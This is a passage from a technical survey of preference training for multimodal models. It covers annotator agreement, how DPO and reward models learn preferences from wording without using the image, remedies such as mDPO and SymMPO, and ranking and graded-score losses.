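$$2a-1 = (2q_h-1)(2q_m-1)$$

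where $q_h$ is the accuracy of the people and $q_m$ that of the model. People could then be right 84% of the time about sounds, just as they were about text in the first calculation, and agreement would still be 58.7% if the model were right only 63% of the time. In that case, the drop would show a weakness in the AI model and not in human labels.

### Harder pairs or a worse format

Annotators also used binary labels for text, where they agreed 73.2% of the time, so the format alone can't explain the lower agreement on other tasks. Binary labels may suit multimodal responses badly, as Ji and colleagues suggest, but the multimodal pairs may also have been harder to judge.

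The second explanation is plausible because the responses came from different sets of models. Ji and colleagues used models of very different strengths for text, from Alpaca-7B to LLaMA2-70B-Chat, but only Chameleon-7B for text with images. Two responses from the same model are often similar in quality. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark for reward models that handle text and images, reports that AI judges' agreement with human preferences was up to 12 percentage points lower on pairs from the same model than on pairs from different models.

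Near-ties are common when viewers compare good video generators. In the human evaluation for *Reward Lightning* (2026), a method for speeding up video generation, 28% to 48% of votes were ties, depending on which system it was compared with. Forcing annotators to choose a winner in such pairs would lower agreement.

A fairer test keeps the content the same and changes only the medium. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 prompts with two AI responses each and had a synthetic voice read the responses aloud. Some of the 94 participants read responses and the others listened to them, and all gave ratings from 1 to 100. About nine people rated each response as text and about nine rated it as audio.

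The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the responses rather than from the raters or chance. For a single rater, it was 0.31 for audio and 0.24 for text, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the average of about nine raters, it was 0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text. Listeners were no less consistent than readers, but the audio was text read aloud clearly, so the result may not carry over to music, sound effects or video, where the responses differ in how they sound or look.

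The medium affected which response people preferred. On average, readers and listeners rated the same response higher on only 53 of the 100 prompts, which is close to chance. Some of this mismatch is probably noise, since agreement was higher on pairs with a clear winner. But the effect of the medium also varied between prompts by more than chance would explain. Labels from readers are therefore a poor substitute for labels from listeners, even when the words are identical.

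Broukhim and colleagues also cite earlier agreement rates of 73% to 77% for text summaries, 63% for helpful and harmless text responses, and 60% for music. So annotators can agree as little on text as they did on most of Ji and colleagues' multimodal tasks.

Better instructions can raise agreement without changing the format. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) asked three experts to mark responses to image prompts as correct or incorrect. In pilot rounds, some experts objected to debatable details, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers then told the experts to look for major errors and omissions, and explained what counted as major. The share of unanimous verdicts rose from 61% to 75%, which means that agreement between any two experts rose from 74% to 83%. In comparisons between two responses, the share without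 disagreement rose from 63% to 75%.

These gains are at least as large as those from language feedback, even though the experts still answered yes or no, so at least some disagreement comes from unclear questions. However, telling experts to focus on major errors can also raise agreement by leading them to ignore small faults that users would notice.

### Mistakes and differences in taste

The cost calculation treats every minority vote as a mistake. But agreement would also be 58.7% if nobody made mistakes and, on every pair, 71% of people preferred one response and 29% the other. The formula is the same, except that $q$ is now the share of people who prefer the more popular response.

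Adding annotators makes the majority label more likely to be right if the disagreement is noise. But if their tastes really differ, a larger panel only measures the 71% more precisely. A policy trained on the majority's choice will still disappoint the other 29%, and a better labelling format won't make them agree.

Asking the same annotators again can help separate random mistakes from differences in taste. Annotators who make random mistakes will contradict their own earlier choices about as often as they contradict each other, while those with different tastes will mostly repeat their choices. A habit can look like taste in this test, so the order of the responses should also be swapped. Broukhim and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to whichever response came second, in both text and audio. Unlike texts, recordings can't be compared side by side, so listeners have to hear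 one after the other. Swapping the order for half the annotators cancels this bias in the average, although it makes individual labels disagree more.

There is good evidence that annotators really disagree about text. Wang and colleagues point to systematic differences in annotators' values, in how they read a scoring guide, and in how they weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. Their reward model predicts a distribution of possible rewards for each response. When they compared these distributions with repeated human annotations, the distributions had more peaks where people disagreed more.

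Taste probably plays a larger part in judging music than in reading a medicine label. Ji and colleagues scored aesthetics alongside prompt adherence, so their overall preferences mix questions of taste with questions that have a right answer. They acknowledge that their 45 annotators were not very diverse. A more diverse group might disagree more about taste, and more careful annotation would not remove that disagreement.

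### How a shared comment can raise agreement

Agreement may be higher with language feedback because writing a critique makes annotators look more carefully, so more of them notice the flicker. It may also be higher because annotators read the same comment and follow it. Ji and colleagues report that both human annotators and AI models wrote comments, but do not say whether the ten annotators in the agreement study wrote their own comments, read someone else's, or saw them before choosing.

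The difference matters because a shared comment can raise agreement while making labels less accurate. Suppose annotators of generated sounds are right 71% of the time on their own. They then see a comment that favours one response at random, and each annotator follows it 49% of the time. Agreement rises from 58.7% to 64.3%, exactly the increase in the table, but accuracy falls from 71% to 61%. Adding annotators doesn't solve the problem, because everyone who follows a wrong comment makes the same mistake. The estimate of 1.6 times as many labels as text assumes independent errors, so it would then be wrong.

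Nothing suggests that the real comments were random, and a good comment could raise both agreement and accuracy. But the agreement figures alone can't show whether accuracy also rose. A better test would use pairs with a known answer, such as photos of medicine labels, and have each annotator independently write a comment before choosing. A control group would spend the same time on each pair without writing anything, to separate the effect of the comment from the effect of looking longer.

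### Agreement in other multimodal datasets

Other teams report agreement from about 65% to 97%, partly because they asked different questions and kept different pairs. For *SpeechCritic* (2026), raters chose between two spoken translations of an English utterance. For *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (2025), they listened to a recording and chose the better of two captions. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) asked a narrower question, which of two images better matched a prompt, and one image was wrong by design. In *UVE* (2025), a benchmark for AI judges of video, annotators compared two generated videos. *MMMG* (2025) is a benchmark for generated images, audio and mixed outputs.

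Some of these teams report kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. It is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. When people choose each of two options about half the time, kappa equals $2a-1$, the same quantity that determines how many labels are needed.

| Source | Agreement | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| *SpeechCritic*, English–Spanish | 64.7% (from vote counts) | No ties allowed |
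| *SpeechCritic*, English–Japanese | 72.5% (from vote counts) | No ties allowed |
| *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* | Kappa 0.41 to 0.45, or about 70% to 72% | Three annotators, 30 recordings in each test set |
| *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* | Average kappa 0.68, from 0.41 to 0.87 between pairs of annotators | Ties allowed |
| *UVE* | Kappa 0.80 | Annotators had skipped pairs they were unsure about |
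| Hu and colleagues | 95.6% | About half of the pairs removed |
| *MMMG* | 97.1% on average | Lowest figure 91.7% |

The two *SpeechCritic* rows differ by almost 8 points, although the medium and the instructions were the same. Agreement on the audio captions was 8 to 10 points higher than on Ji and colleagues' similar task of answering in text about a recording. Because similar tasks can differ this much, it is hard to attribute a 10-point drop to the medium.

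The highest agreement figures partly reflect which pairs the researchers kept. Hu and colleagues had three annotators rate each of about 5,900 pairs on a seven-point scale. They removed a pair if its ratings were more than four points apart, its average rating was close to the middle of the scale, or the majority vote was a tie. The 95.6% agreement rate therefore applies only to the remaining pairs, not to generated images in general. Similarly, *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark in which annotators judge each pair by a written criterion, discarded 15% of its examples because preferences conflicted.

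Filtering makes sense for a benchmark, which needs reliable answers. In training data, it also removes the pairs on which tastes differ, so a reward model is not trained on that disagreement. A cheaper alternative is to buy more labels only for the pairs where they are likely to help. Broukhim and colleagues found that people agreed more on pairs to which an AI model gave clearly different ratings. They suggest using two raters for those pairs and three for the rest, which would cut the cost of labeling the clear pairs by a third.

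A reward model can also match annotators' ratings better than the annotators match each other's. *GSRM* (2026), a project on rewards for natural-sounding speech, reports a correlation of 0.53 between different people's ratings and treats it as an upper bound for an automatic predictor. But both people's ratings contain noise. If that noise is independent, a predictor that captured exactly what the raters have in common would correlate with a single rater at $\sqrt{0.53}$, or 0.73. Similarly, if Ji and colleagues' annotators of generated sounds really were right 71% of the time, a perfect reward model would match 71% of their individual labels, even though two annotators match each other only 58.7% of the time.

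## When a model learns the preference without looking at the image

Annotators can study an image closely, agree with each other, and still produce labels that a model learns to predict without the image. Suppose an annotator enlarges the photo of the medicine label, reads "5 mg", and prefers the answer "The dose is 5 mg" to "The dose appears to be 50 mg, and a glass of water stands beside the bottle". A model may be able to predict this choice from the wording alone. If rejected responses across the dataset tend to be wordier or to mention extra objects, a model that avoids such wording will match most of the labels.

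Nothing in the DPO loss prevents this. With an image $m$ and a question $q$ as the prompt, the loss on one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(m,q,y_c) - h_\theta(m,q,y_r)\big)$$

where $h_\theta$ is again $\beta$ times the log-ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. A policy that comes to favour the concise answer over the wordy one, whatever the photo shows, can lower this loss just as far as a policy that has read the label.

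Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, named this failure unconditional preference because the learned preference doesn't depend on the image. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small model that answers questions about images, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training without the images. On MMHalBench, a hallucination test, the version trained without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better. Adding more pairs didn't help ordinary DPO either.

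In the same study, DPO raised the hallucination rate of a larger model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 57% to 65% on MMHalBench. That benchmark has only 96 images, so the difference is about eight answers, and some of it could be chance. On Object HalBench, the share of LLaVA's image descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 54.7% to 49.0% after DPO. The evidence that DPO made little use of the images is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased hallucination.

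### Keeping the response and changing the image

Wang, Zhou and colleagues' remedy, mDPO, adds two losses to the ordinary one. The first keeps the question and the chosen response and changes only the image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(m,q,y_c) - h_\theta(m^-,q,y_c)\big)$$

Here $m^-$ is a random crop that keeps less than 20% of the original image $m$. For the photo of the medicine label, the crop might show only a corner of the table. Training then makes "The dose is 5 mg" more likely with the full photo than with the crop.

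A preference for certain wording can't lower this loss, because both terms contain the same response. If the policy has only learned to favour concise answers, $h_\theta$ rises equally in both terms, so their difference stays at zero and the loss stays at 0.69. To lower the loss, the policy has to treat the two images differently.

The altered image should be close to the original but no longer support the answer. When the altered images were small crops, 27.0% of Bunny's descriptions on Object HalBench mentioned an absent object. The figure was 33.7% with crops that kept 20% to 50% of the image and 40.7% with unrelated images. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that unrelated images are too easy to tell apart from the originals.

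The second added loss deals with a different weakness of DPO. Ordinary DPO depends only on the gap between two responses, so the chosen response can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. If, with $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen response becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, the loss is 0.63, the same as if the chosen response had become twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely. The lost probability goes to other responses, which no annotator compared. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that the likelihood of chosen responses often fell during DPO, and added an anchor:

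$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(m,q,y_c) - \delta\big)$$

With mDPO's setting of $\delta = 0$, the anchor loss is 0.73 if the chosen response becomes half as likely and 0.66 if it becomes twice as likely. This discourages a fall in the chosen response's likelihood but does not prevent it. The full mDPO loss is the sum of the DPO loss, the image loss and the anchor loss.

*LeanPO* (2025) addresses falling likelihood in video models by changing the data instead. The model uses information about the correct answer to revise its own first attempt, so the chosen response is close to what the model would already write.

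### What mDPO gained and what it cost

| Model and training | MMHalBench score, 0 to 6 | MMHalBench hallucination rate | Object HalBench descriptions with an absent object | Objects mentioned on AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B before | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% | 75.6% |
| Bunny-3B, DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% | 74.1% |
| Bunny-3B, mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-7B before | 2.19 | 57% | 54.7% | 51.8% |
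| LLaVA-7B, DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 49.0% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-7B, mDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 35.7% | 52.4% |

Experts also compared Bunny's mDPO and DPO answers on MMHalBench, and judged the mDPO answer better or equal in 89% of cases.

About half of Bunny's gain in score with mDPO over DPO came from one of the eight question types, questions with a false premise about the image. The average score on these rose from 1.50 to 4.17. Ignoring the image should hurt most on such questions, but because so much of the gain came from them, the average gain overstates the improvement on ordinary questions. On questions about attributes such as colour, mDPO scored slightly lower than DPO.

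The last column of the table comes from AMBER, another hallucination test, and shows the share of an image's objects that a description covers. Bunny's descriptions covered less after mDPO (67.4%) than after DPO (74.1%), so some of the drop in hallucinations may come from saying less. This explanation fits LLaVA less well. After mDPO, LLaVA covered slightly more objects than before any preference training, while the share of its AMBER responses with a hallucination fell from 34.7% to 24.5%.

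The two added losses worked much better together than separately. DPO alone scored 2.28 with Bunny. Adding only the anchor raised the score by 0.08, adding only the image pairs raised it by 0.22, and adding both raised it by 0.68. A policy can lower the image loss by making the chosen response less likely with both images, as long as its probability falls more with the cropped one. The anchor discourages this, which may be why the combination worked better.

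### A binary signal can be enough to make the image matter

Like a binary preference label, an image pair doesn't record how strong a preference is or the reason for it, and it doesn't need an annotator. Some of the problems with multimodal preference training therefore come from what differs within the pair, and more detailed feedback on the same pair wouldn't necessarily fix them.

An image pair is still an unusual comparison. It sets one response against itself under two prompts, while a binary preference label compares two responses to one prompt. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, point out that this breaks the derivation of DPO. The awkward $Z$ term cancels only when both responses share a prompt. With two images, the reward difference also contains

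$$\beta\log Z(m,q) - \beta\log Z(m^-,q)$$

which mDPO leaves out. The image loss may still be a useful training signal, but it isn't the Bradley–Terry loss that it resembles.

A policy could also take a different shortcut by making every detailed answer less likely whenever an image looks cropped, without checking whether the answer fits the image.

Liu and colleagues' method, SymMPO, uses two similar photos, $m$ and $m'$, with a good answer to the same question for each, $y$ and $y'$. Each answer is the chosen response for its own photo and the rejected response for the other:

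$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sym}} = -\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(m,q,y) - h_\theta(m,q,y')\big) - \log\sigma\big(h_\theta(m',q,y') - h_\theta(m',q,y)\big)$$

Suppose one photo shows a 5 mg label and the other a 50 mg label. If the policy favors "5 mg" regardless of the photo, the loss term for the first photo falls, but the term for the second rises by more. If the policy responds to a photo's quality, the effect is the same for both answers and cancels within each term. The policy therefore has to match answers to photos to reduce the total loss. Each loss term compares two responses to the same prompt, so the $Z$ terms cancel and the labels are ordinary binary preference labels.

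Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, kept mDPO's fixed response but used several wrong images. A single wrong image may teach only one distinction. If it shows a green apple instead of a red one, the policy may learn about colour but still confuse apples with pears. With wrong images $m_1^-$ to $m_N^-$, the loss is

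$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\big(h_\theta(m_i^-,q,y_c) - h_\theta(m,q,y_c)\big)\Big)$$

which equals the mDPO image loss when $N = 1$. Their method, MISP-DPO, selects images that differ from the original in different ways. Three worked best, and five made results worse on one benchmark.

Both teams reran DPO and mDPO for comparison. The table gives hallucination rates on MMHalBench, where each answer changes the rate by about one percentage point. The last column gives results for each team's new method, SymMPO or MISP-DPO.

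| Study and model | Before | DPO | mDPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, LLaVA-7B | 56.2% | 49.0% | 50.0% | 42.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, LLaVA-13B | 59.4% | 45.8% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Li, Wang and colleagues, LLaVA-7B | 51.0% | 37.5% | 49.8% | 32.3% |
| Li, Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.1% | 11.5% | 14.9% | 11.5% |
| Li, Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.3% | 18.8% | 21.3% | 13.5% |

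In these reruns, mDPO lost most of its advantage. It did worse than plain DPO on all three models that Li, Wang and colleagues tested, although the comparison may be unfair. They ran mDPO at its original $\beta = 0.1$ but their own method at 0.5, and their method did worse at 0.1.

Plain DPO also did much better here than in the 2024 experiment, where it raised LLaVA-7B's hallucination rate. The training pairs are a plausible reason. Li, Wang and colleagues used RLHF-V, a dataset in which people corrected the faulty segments of responses. Liu and colleagues built both responses from claims that either agreed or disagreed with a detailed caption of the image. In both datasets, the two responses in each pair differ mainly in their factual claims about the image. But the studies also used different settings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

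Image contrasts don't help on every task. When Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-7B, its accuracy on AMBER's factual questions was 71.3% with DPO, 80.6% with mDPO and 82.6% with SymMPO. But on Object HalBench, which tests detailed descriptions, the model hallucinated in 12.9% of responses with DPO, 19.9% with mDPO and 19.5% with SymMPO. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher rates to small errors in the captions used to build their training pairs, though DPO used the same pairs.

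### The same shortcut in reward models

A policy trained with PPO can learn the shortcut indirectly, from a reward model that ignores images. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models on three datasets of image questions and captions. These models averaged 91.4% accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset, and models trained and tested without images scored only 1.2 points lower.

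The accuracy of the ordinary reward models fell to 68.1% on pairs from the other datasets. The model trained on POVID, a dataset whose rejected responses are correct answers with hallucinations inserted, scored 100% on its own test pairs but only 47.8% on one of the other datasets, slightly worse than guessing. The inserted hallucinations often added descriptions irrelevant to the question, so a model could identify the rejected response without looking at the image.

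Li, Wen and colleagues then split the unfamiliar pairs by whether a text-only reward model judged them correctly. The ordinary reward models were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong. Some of those pairs may be harder, but a gap this large suggests that the ordinary models rely heavily on wording. Length explains only a little of this reliance. When Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the test sets so that chosen and rejected responses were equally often the longer one, the text-only models remained highly accurate.

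Their remedy keeps the binary labels and changes how much each pair counts. A text-only reward model trains alongside the ordinary one, and each pair receives the weight

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}$ are the two models' losses on that pair. If the text-only model puts the chosen response 2 points behind and the full model puts it 2 points ahead, the weight is 0.94. If the text-only model puts it 2 points ahead and the full model is undecided, the weight is 0.15. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that wording can't settle. Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, and accuracy on familiar ones fell by about a point.

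Reweighting also made the reward model better at choosing answers. Without any selection, the score on MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, was 43.4. It fell to 39.9 when the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V picked the best of 64 answers to each question, but rose to 44.5 when the reweighted model picked them.

Other teams try to remove wording cues when they create the pairs. *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (2025) warns that rejected responses made from randomly distorted images may not be clearly wrong and often differ greatly from what the model would normally write. *Self-alignment of Large Video Language Models with Refined Regularized Preference Optimization* (2025) makes long rejected responses by rewriting the correct ones with wrong details, so both have a similar structure. This removes cues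 from length and layout, but a wrong detail may still be less plausible than the true one, which a text-only model could exploit.

Tests need the same check as training data. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports results for Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma4-31B and GLM-4.6V-Flash with all images removed. Scores on three of 13 tasks barely changed, while scores on tasks that depended on the image fell by up to 60 points. On a multiple-choice counting task with a fixed layout, Gemma4-31B scored 100% without seeing an image. A good score on an image test is therefore weak evidence that a model used the image, though these results don't show that preference training caused the shortcut.

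### Video and sound

A video preference pair can keep the response the same and change the clip, for example by reversing it. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *PaMi-VDPO* that the altered clip sometimes still supports the response. Reversing a video of a dog playing with a ball makes "the dog catches the ball, then drops it" wrong, but "the ball is red" remains true. Training on a pair with the second response makes the model less likely to give a correct answer about the reversed clip.

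To test this, Ding and colleagues trained one model on 3,000 questions about order or motion and another on 3,000 randomly selected questions. Both used clips with shuffled frames as the rejected input. The first model hallucinated less and kept its general ability. The second became worse on general tests, and its training was unstable. Their remedy creates several altered clips for each question and gives most weight to the one that changes the model's output most. With 10,000 examples, this improved the base model by 5.3% on a video hallucination benchmark. However, the weighting rule gives little weight to an alteration the model overlooks completely, although that may be where training is most needed.

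A model that takes both audio and video can ignore either one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OmniDPO*, tested Qwen2.5-Omni on questions about sounds that a video suggests but may not contain. Ordinary DPO raised accuracy only from 67.6% to 68.7%. Adding pairs with noisy video and pairs with noisy audio raised it to 77.5%. On a different test, the share of absent sounds that the model correctly reported as absent fell from 78.0% to 63.0% when only the noisy-video pairs were used.

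Noise may leave the original sound recognisable, so Baid, Xue and Grauman (2026), in *Don't Let the Video Speak*, replaced the soundtrack with one from another clip. A model that reports a siren because it sees a police car will then often be wrong. They combined two kinds of pairs:

- The response describes the original clip, and only the soundtrack changes.
- The soundtrack has already been swapped, and the prompt asks what can be heard. The chosen response describes the new sounds, and the rejected one describes the picture.

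On the same kind of question, Video-LLaMA2 scored 74.0% before training, 76.0% after DPO, 78.4% with Chen and colleagues' method and 79.9% with the new pairs. Baid and colleagues also found that training on only the first kind of pair made the model worse at questions about the picture. The second kind may still contain a wording cue, since one response describes sounds and the other sights.

Preference pairs can also teach a model to rely less on an input. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, a 2026 paper on conflicting text and images, the rejected answer in all 1,834 training pairs was the one that a misleading image supported. After DPO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed such images less often, but it relied more on text in one of two input orders.

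### Whether richer feedback would prevent the shortcut

A reward model can learn to predict a score from wording alone, just as it can predict a label. If wordy answers usually get 1 out of 3, the model can give them 1 without checking the image. Having people correct individual segments, as they did for RLHF-V, doesn't necessarily prevent this. A reward model trained and tested on RLHF-V's pairs without images reached 85.5% accuracy, compared with 87.0% with images.

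Even rewarding correct answers doesn't prevent the problem. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B on video questions with such a reward. Between about steps 16 and 24, the share of answers that stayed the same when the frames were shuffled rose from roughly 76% to 91%. Xu then penalized correct answers that shuffling didn't change. The strongest penalty lowered the share to 48%, but accuracy also fell, from 82% to 55%. Xu attributes the lost accuracy mainly to the removal of lucky guesses. Ding and colleagues' results suggest another possible cause, since many correct answers don't depend on frame order and the penalty would punish those too. Xu's study covers only one model.

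Written comments have a potential advantage because they can identify the relevant evidence in a photo, as in "the label says 5 mg, not 50 mg." But a model can learn to write plausible criticism without using the image. *MJ1* (2026) describes a related problem in models that judge responses. Their attention to the image fades as they write long explanations, so the final score often has little basis in the image. The paper proposes having the judge describe the image first and then check each claim against that description.

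Developers can test any of these formats by repeating the training without images, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues did for binary labels. They can also follow the design of Liu and colleagues' pairs by asking annotators to score the same two answers against two similar photos. "The dose is 5 mg" would get a high score with one photo and a low score with the other, so no model could predict both scores from the wording alone.

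## Rankings and graded scores

Better-chosen pairs can train a model to use the photo of the medicine label, but they don't record that misreading the dose is worse than writing a clumsy caption. Annotators can give more information about each prompt by ranking several responses from best to worst, which produces more comparisons but doesn't show how much better one response is than another. To record the size of a difference, they need to use numbers, either by scoring each response or by rating how much better one is than another.

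### Ranking four videos

The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If an annotator ranks $m$ responses in the order $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_m$, the probability of that ranking is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_m \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\exp r(x,y_i)}{\sum_{j=i}^{m} \exp r(x,y_j)}$$

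With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose four videos of the dog and the ball, V1 to V4, have rewards of 2.08, 1.39, 0.69 and 0, so their exponentials are 8, 4, 2 and 1. These add up to 15, so the annotator picks V1 first with probability 8/15. With V1 removed, V2 comes next with probability 4/7, and V3 then beats V4 with probability 2/3. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 20% for the whole ranking. The reverse order has probability 0.3%, and an annotator who ordered the videos at random would produce each ranking 4.2% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed rankings more probable.

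There are 24 ways to rank four videos, so a ranking carries at most $\log_2 24$, or about 4.6 bits, compared with at most one bit for a binary label on two videos. Per video watched, the maximum is about 1.15 bits for the ranking and half a bit for the label.

A ranking of four also yields six preference pairs, but these aren't six independent judgements. Six separate votes could come out in 64 ways, and 40 of those contain a contradiction, such as V1 over V2, V2 over V3 and V3 over V1, which a ranking rules out. Once the annotator has put V1 above V2 and V2 above V3, the order of V1 and V3 is already decided. One mistake can also make several pairs wrong. If V1 should be first but the annotator puts it last, all three pairs that include V1 are wrong.

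Separate votes do contradict each other in practice. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark from about 94,000 human comparisons between 19 models' answers to questions about videos. Combining the annotators' votes gave 57,998 links from a better answer to a worse one, and the team had to delete about 22% of these links to get consistent rankings. An annotator who ranks all the answers in one sitting cannot record a contradiction, so a ranking may look more consistent than the judgements behind it.

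A ranking still doesn't show how strongly one video is preferred to another. V2 might be almost as good as V1 or far worse. V4 is probably further from V1 in quality than V2 is, but a video's position also depends on what else is in the set. Two near-copies of V1 would push a slightly weaker video down to fourth place. The impossibility theorem for better-or-worse labels therefore applies to rankings too.

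An annotator ranking videos has to watch every clip, often more than once. Sorting four clips can take five pairwise comparisons, and annotators can't skim a video for flicker the way they can skim text for errors.

### Learning from the whole order or only the winner

A conventional reward model processes the prompt with one response at a time. To score four answers about a video, it has to process the video four times. Yang and colleagues trained a reward model with 4 billion parameters that takes in the video once, followed by all the answers, and puts out a score for each. Its training data consisted of 436,000 preference samples from ten datasets, and about 35% of the samples had more than two ranked responses. The loss is

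$$-\log\frac{\exp r_{\text{best}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp r_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of responses. This is the first factor of the Plackett–Luce formula, so it uses the winner and ignores the order of the rest. For the four dog videos, the loss is 0.63 whatever order the annotator gave V2, V3 and V4.

Yang and colleagues also tried the full Plackett–Luce loss on a subset of 73,000 samples. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 63.8% with the full ranking and 64.8% with only the winner. The order of the losers didn't help, but all six benchmarks test whether a model finds the best of two or four responses, which suits the simpler loss. If the result holds more widely, annotators could pick the best of four clips without ranking the other three, though each answer would then carry at most 2 bits of information instead of 4.6.

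Scoring the answers together lets the model compare "5 mg" with "50 mg" directly, because each score can depend on the answers earlier in the sequence. The team shuffled the answers during training so that the model wouldn't learn to favour a position. With Molmo2-4B as the underlying model, joint scoring averaged 64.8%, against 54.0% for separate scoring with a Bradley–Terry loss. The gap was smaller with Qwen3-VL-4B, at 65.1% against 63.0%, and separate scoring did better on three of the six benchmarks.

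After training on all the data, the Molmo2 version had a higher average than much larger judges that write out a verdict:

| Judge | Average of six benchmarks | Best of four answers, images | Best of four answers, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' model (4B) | 71.2% | 62.5% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.5% | 87.1% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.9% | 71.2% | 49.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.7% | 72.9% | 49.1% |
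| R1-Reward (7B), writes reasons and compares pairs | 66.5% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

Random guessing would pick the best of four answers 25% of the time. The small model's lead comes mainly from two of the pairwise image benchmarks, and GPT-5 was far better at choosing among four answers about an image. Joint scoring has a clearer advantage in speed, and was up to 3.9 times as fast as separate scoring with four answers about a video. With images it was about twice as fast, because an image makes up less of the input than a video does.

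Joint scores also worked better for training a policy. Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train Molmo2-4B on open-ended prompts, with four responses per prompt. The model's win rate on WildVision, a test of open-ended answers about images, rose from 54.6% to 60.2% with the joint reward model but only to 55.8% with the separate one. The two reward models differ in both loss and scoring method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of learning from more than two responses.

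Ranking methods for image generators often learn from less than an annotator's complete order. *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) does use a ranked dataset, on which it trains diffusion models with a method called RankDPO. *Sell It Before You Make It* (2025), on generated product images for online shops, applies Plackett–Luce to images sorted only into positive and negative. The ideal ranking then only has to put every positive image ahead of every negative one. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (Wu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) combines expert examples with negative examples that the policy generates during training.

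More losers don't automatically make a better training signal. Li, Wang and colleagues, whose MISP-DPO method puts one correct image ahead of three wrong ones, also tried choosing the wrong images at random. The table gives the average improvement over the untrained model on their benchmarks:

| Model | DPO on pairs of responses | With three random wrong images | With three selected wrong images |
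|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 21.1% | 22.2% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.9% | −0.4% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.1% | 8.6% | 19.9% |

Random images gave LLaVA almost no improvement and made both Qwen models worse. A program chose all of these images, so the experiment didn't test human rankings, but a human ranking could have the same problem if the extra clips have flaws that teach the model little.

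### Four losses for graded feedback

The simplest way to train on scores is regression. If an annotator gave response $y$ a score of $z$, the reward model's loss is

$$\big(r(x,y) - z\big)^2$$

Each scored response is a training example by itself, so the developer doesn't need pairs. If video A scored 2, the reward model is trained to output 2 for it. The rewards are then on the annotators' scale and reflect any inconsistencies in how they used it.

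Developers can also keep the pairwise comparison and add the strength of the preference, $s$. Let $\Delta$ be the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. The strength can be used as a margin that $\Delta$ has to exceed inside the Bradley–Terry loss, as a weight that multiplies the pair's loss, or as a target for $\Delta$. The table compares these losses at $\Delta = 2$. The push is the rate at which the loss falls as $\Delta$ grows, so training shrinks $\Delta$ when the push is negative.

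| Loss | Formula | Push if "slightly better" ($s=1$) | Push if "much better" ($s=3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Margin | $-\log\sigma(\Delta - s)$ | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Weight | $-s\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Squared error | $(\Delta - s)^2$ | −2 | 2 |

A weight gives a strong preference more influence when it conflicts with weaker ones, but it doesn't set a larger target for the gap. A margin loss keeps widening the gap until it is well above $s$. Only the squared error also penalizes a gap for being too large. If everyone rejects a response with a spelling mistake but says the difference is tiny, the plain, weighted and margin losses all keep widening the gap, while the squared error stops at the stated size.

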